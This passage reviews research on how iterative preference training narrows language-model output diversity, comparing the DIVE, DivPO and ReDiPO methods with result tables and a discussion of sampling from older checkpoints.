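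The team ran six rounds with Mistral 7B and tested each step separately. The table shows distinct n-grams among correct answers and single-attempt accuracy for the best round of each loop with 50 new solutions per problem.

| Loop | GSM8K variety | GSM8K accuracy | MATH variety | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.309 | 71.8% | 0.612 | 18.6% |
| With earlier candidates | 0.348 | 71.6% | 0.635 | 19.0% |
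| With selection for variety | 0.440 | 71.6% | 0.694 | 18.8% |
| With both | 0.448 | 72.2% | 0.692 | 19.4% |

Selection produced most of the gain. Earlier candidates helped somewhat here, but with ten new solutions per problem they slightly lowered variety on MATH, from 0.647 to 0.636. The ordinary loop also lost more variety with 50 solutions per problem than with ten, so a larger pool does not prevent the loss without selection for variety.

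In the ordinary loop, correct answers to easy problems lost the most variety. They lost 43.8% of their variety on problems the model solved at least 80% of the time, compared with 19.7% on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. A likely reason is that the model has few correct answers to learn from on the hardest problems.

The extra variety did not help the model solve more problems. With 50 attempts, the ordinary loop's model solved 97.5% of GSM8K and 60.6% of MATH, while the model trained with both steps solved 97.2% and 58.6%. Solutions with different wording or equations may still use the same method. The measured loss of variety may therefore matter less than it seems for tasks with a single correct answer. It matters more for stories or ideas, where several answers are useful to the same person.

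### Choosing unusual good responses and common poor ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes only the choice of pairs. Its method, DivPO, scores a set of responses with a reward model and forms a good group and a poor group. A constant $\rho$ sets the score cutoffs. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho = 0.3$, the good group has scores of at least 7 and the poor group has scores of at most 3. The chosen response is the most unusual one in the good group, and the rejected response is the most common one in the poor group. With $\rho = 0$, the method is the same as best-versus-worst.

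A response's probability under the model is the simplest measure of how unusual it is. DivPO can also use the rarity of the response's words or a language model's judgment.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B invented a person 10,000 times, giving a first name, a birthplace and an occupation in a fixed format. More than 10% of the people were named Astrid. The "fresh pairs" rows below show results from training that used new responses from the current model throughout. The last column is calculated from the other two.

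| Training | Answers in a valid format | Different values, as a share of valid answers | Different values per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 99.3% | 20.4% | about 2,000 |
| DPO, fresh pairs | 100.0% | 8.5% | about 850 |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 98.7% | 45.0% | about 4,400 |
| DivPO, fresh pairs | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

DPO with fixed pairs nearly doubled the number of different values, but the share of different values fell from 24.1% to 20.4%. Lanchantin and colleagues take this drop as a sign that DPO narrows the model. However, this share normally falls as the number of answers grows, and the untrained model gave fewer than half as many valid answers as the DPO model.

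The two DPO rows are easier to compare, since nearly all the answers were valid in both. Fresh pairs cut variety by more than half, even though the labels only separated valid answers from invalid ones, regardless of the name. The most common names probably also appeared most often among the chosen answers, so training made them more common still. This is good evidence that a loop can reduce a model's variety even when the judge has no preference between valid answers.

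For general requests, the team trained on real user prompts and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0. With $\rho = 0.4$, 32 responses to the same prompt contained 1,455 different words on average, compared with 995 after ordinary DPO. The length-controlled win rate was 42.3% versus 41.3%, too small a difference to count as an improvement in quality. With $\rho = 0.5$, where every response is in one group or the other, the number of different words rose to 1,910, but the answers were about twice as long and the win rate fell to 31.3%.

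### Recovering answers from the base model

DivPO can only choose from the responses in its pool. Samuel and colleagues argue that earlier post-training may already have removed many good answers from what a model writes. Their method, ReDiPO, brings them back from the base model:

1. The base model and the tuned model each write 16 responses to a prompt.
2. The tuned model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style, with instructions to keep the content.
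3. One judge removes unsafe responses, and a reward model removes those that score well below the tuned model's average.
4. Each remaining response $i$ gets a novelty score, which is 1 minus its similarity to the most similar other response:

$$D_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i}\ \mathrm{sim}(i, j)$$

5. The method pairs responses with similar rewards and marks the more novel one as chosen. It keeps the 25% of pairs with the largest difference in novelty.

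This makes use of near ties, which are a problem elsewhere. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes some DPO variants that treat such a pair as a tie instead of forcing an arbitrary winner. ReDiPO instead chooses the winner by novelty. Rewriting also makes it harder to distinguish responses by the model that wrote them, so the policy is less likely to learn the base model's style as a shortcut.

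The team trained three tuned models on about 5,500 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions. The table shows the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Base | Tuned | After DPO | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

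ReDiPO recovered 55% to 72% of the variety that the models had lost since pretraining. Most other abilities changed little, but Llama 3.1 8B's score on checkable instructions fell from 74.3% to 68.4%, and Qwen's MT-Bench score fell from 7.45 to 7.04. All three models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests, though the differences are within the margin of error.

DivPO did much worse here than in its own paper. One likely reason is that NoveltyBench counts different answers, while Lanchantin and colleagues mostly counted different words. An improbable response may just be a common answer in unusual wording.

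The table also shows that a further round of DPO doesn't always reduce a tuned model's variety. The drop was clear only for Llama 3.1 8B. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) started from the same model and found that the number of functionally different answers didn't collapse after preference training and sometimes rose. Some of the extra variety was unwanted, because it appeared in tasks with a well-specified answer.

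### Can older checkpoints restore variety?

An older checkpoint can restore variety only if it retains variety that the current model has lost. In the two-style example, the original model writes in style B 40% of the time and the fifth-round model 19%, so the original can supply more style B responses. The fourth-round model, at 23%, adds very little.

The result also depends on whether the judge has to select the older responses. A's share settles at about 65% if the original model's responses go straight into the data, as Meta's earlier samples did for Llama 2, but at about 69% if the original model writes half of the candidates and the judge then picks the winners. Real checkpoints also differ in quality. If the newer model is clearly better, most of the older model's responses become the rejected responses in their pairs, and DPO teaches the policy to avoid them, including any unusual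 ideas they contain.

ReDiPO's ablations (tests that remove one part of the method at a time) show that mixing models isn't enough to preserve variety. With Olmo 3, random pairs from the filtered pool gave a NoveltyBench score of 5.76, barely above the tuned model's 5.57. Choosing pairs from the same pool by novelty gave 7.43. The pool included the base model's responses, but only choosing by novelty made the unusual ones the preferred answers. Without rewriting, the score was 6.64.

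*DIVE* gives the best evidence that older responses contribute something new. It compared a pool that kept solutions from earlier rounds with an equally large pool of fresh ones, selecting for variety in both. The pool with earlier solutions led to more varied outputs on every measure and required generating only 60 solutions per problem over six rounds, instead of 210. Weaker checkpoints do little harm in this setting because an answer checker confirms that the chosen solution is correct, whichever model wrote it. A reward model gives less protection for essays or advice, where an older response may be unusual mainly because it is worse.

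It is still an open question how early a checkpoint to sample from. The base model has the most variety, but the base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed only 9% of checkable instructions, so its responses need rewriting and filtering. A checkpoint from just after supervised fine-tuning would need less work but may already have lost much of the variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras trace this loss through three versions of Olmo 3's post-training. They point out that earlier research blamed particular training methods without separating the effects of the methods from those of the data.

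The answer may also depend on the size of the model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that larger models lose more variety in fine-tuning, but DIVE, DivPO and ReDiPO were tested on models with at most 8 billion parameters. ReDiPO also used a single pass of DPO, so it is unclear whether its gains would last through several rounds. Before adding an old checkpoint to the pool, a developer could sample ten answers per prompt from both it and the current model on a few hundred prompts, discard the poor answers, and count how many of the rest only the old checkpoint gave.
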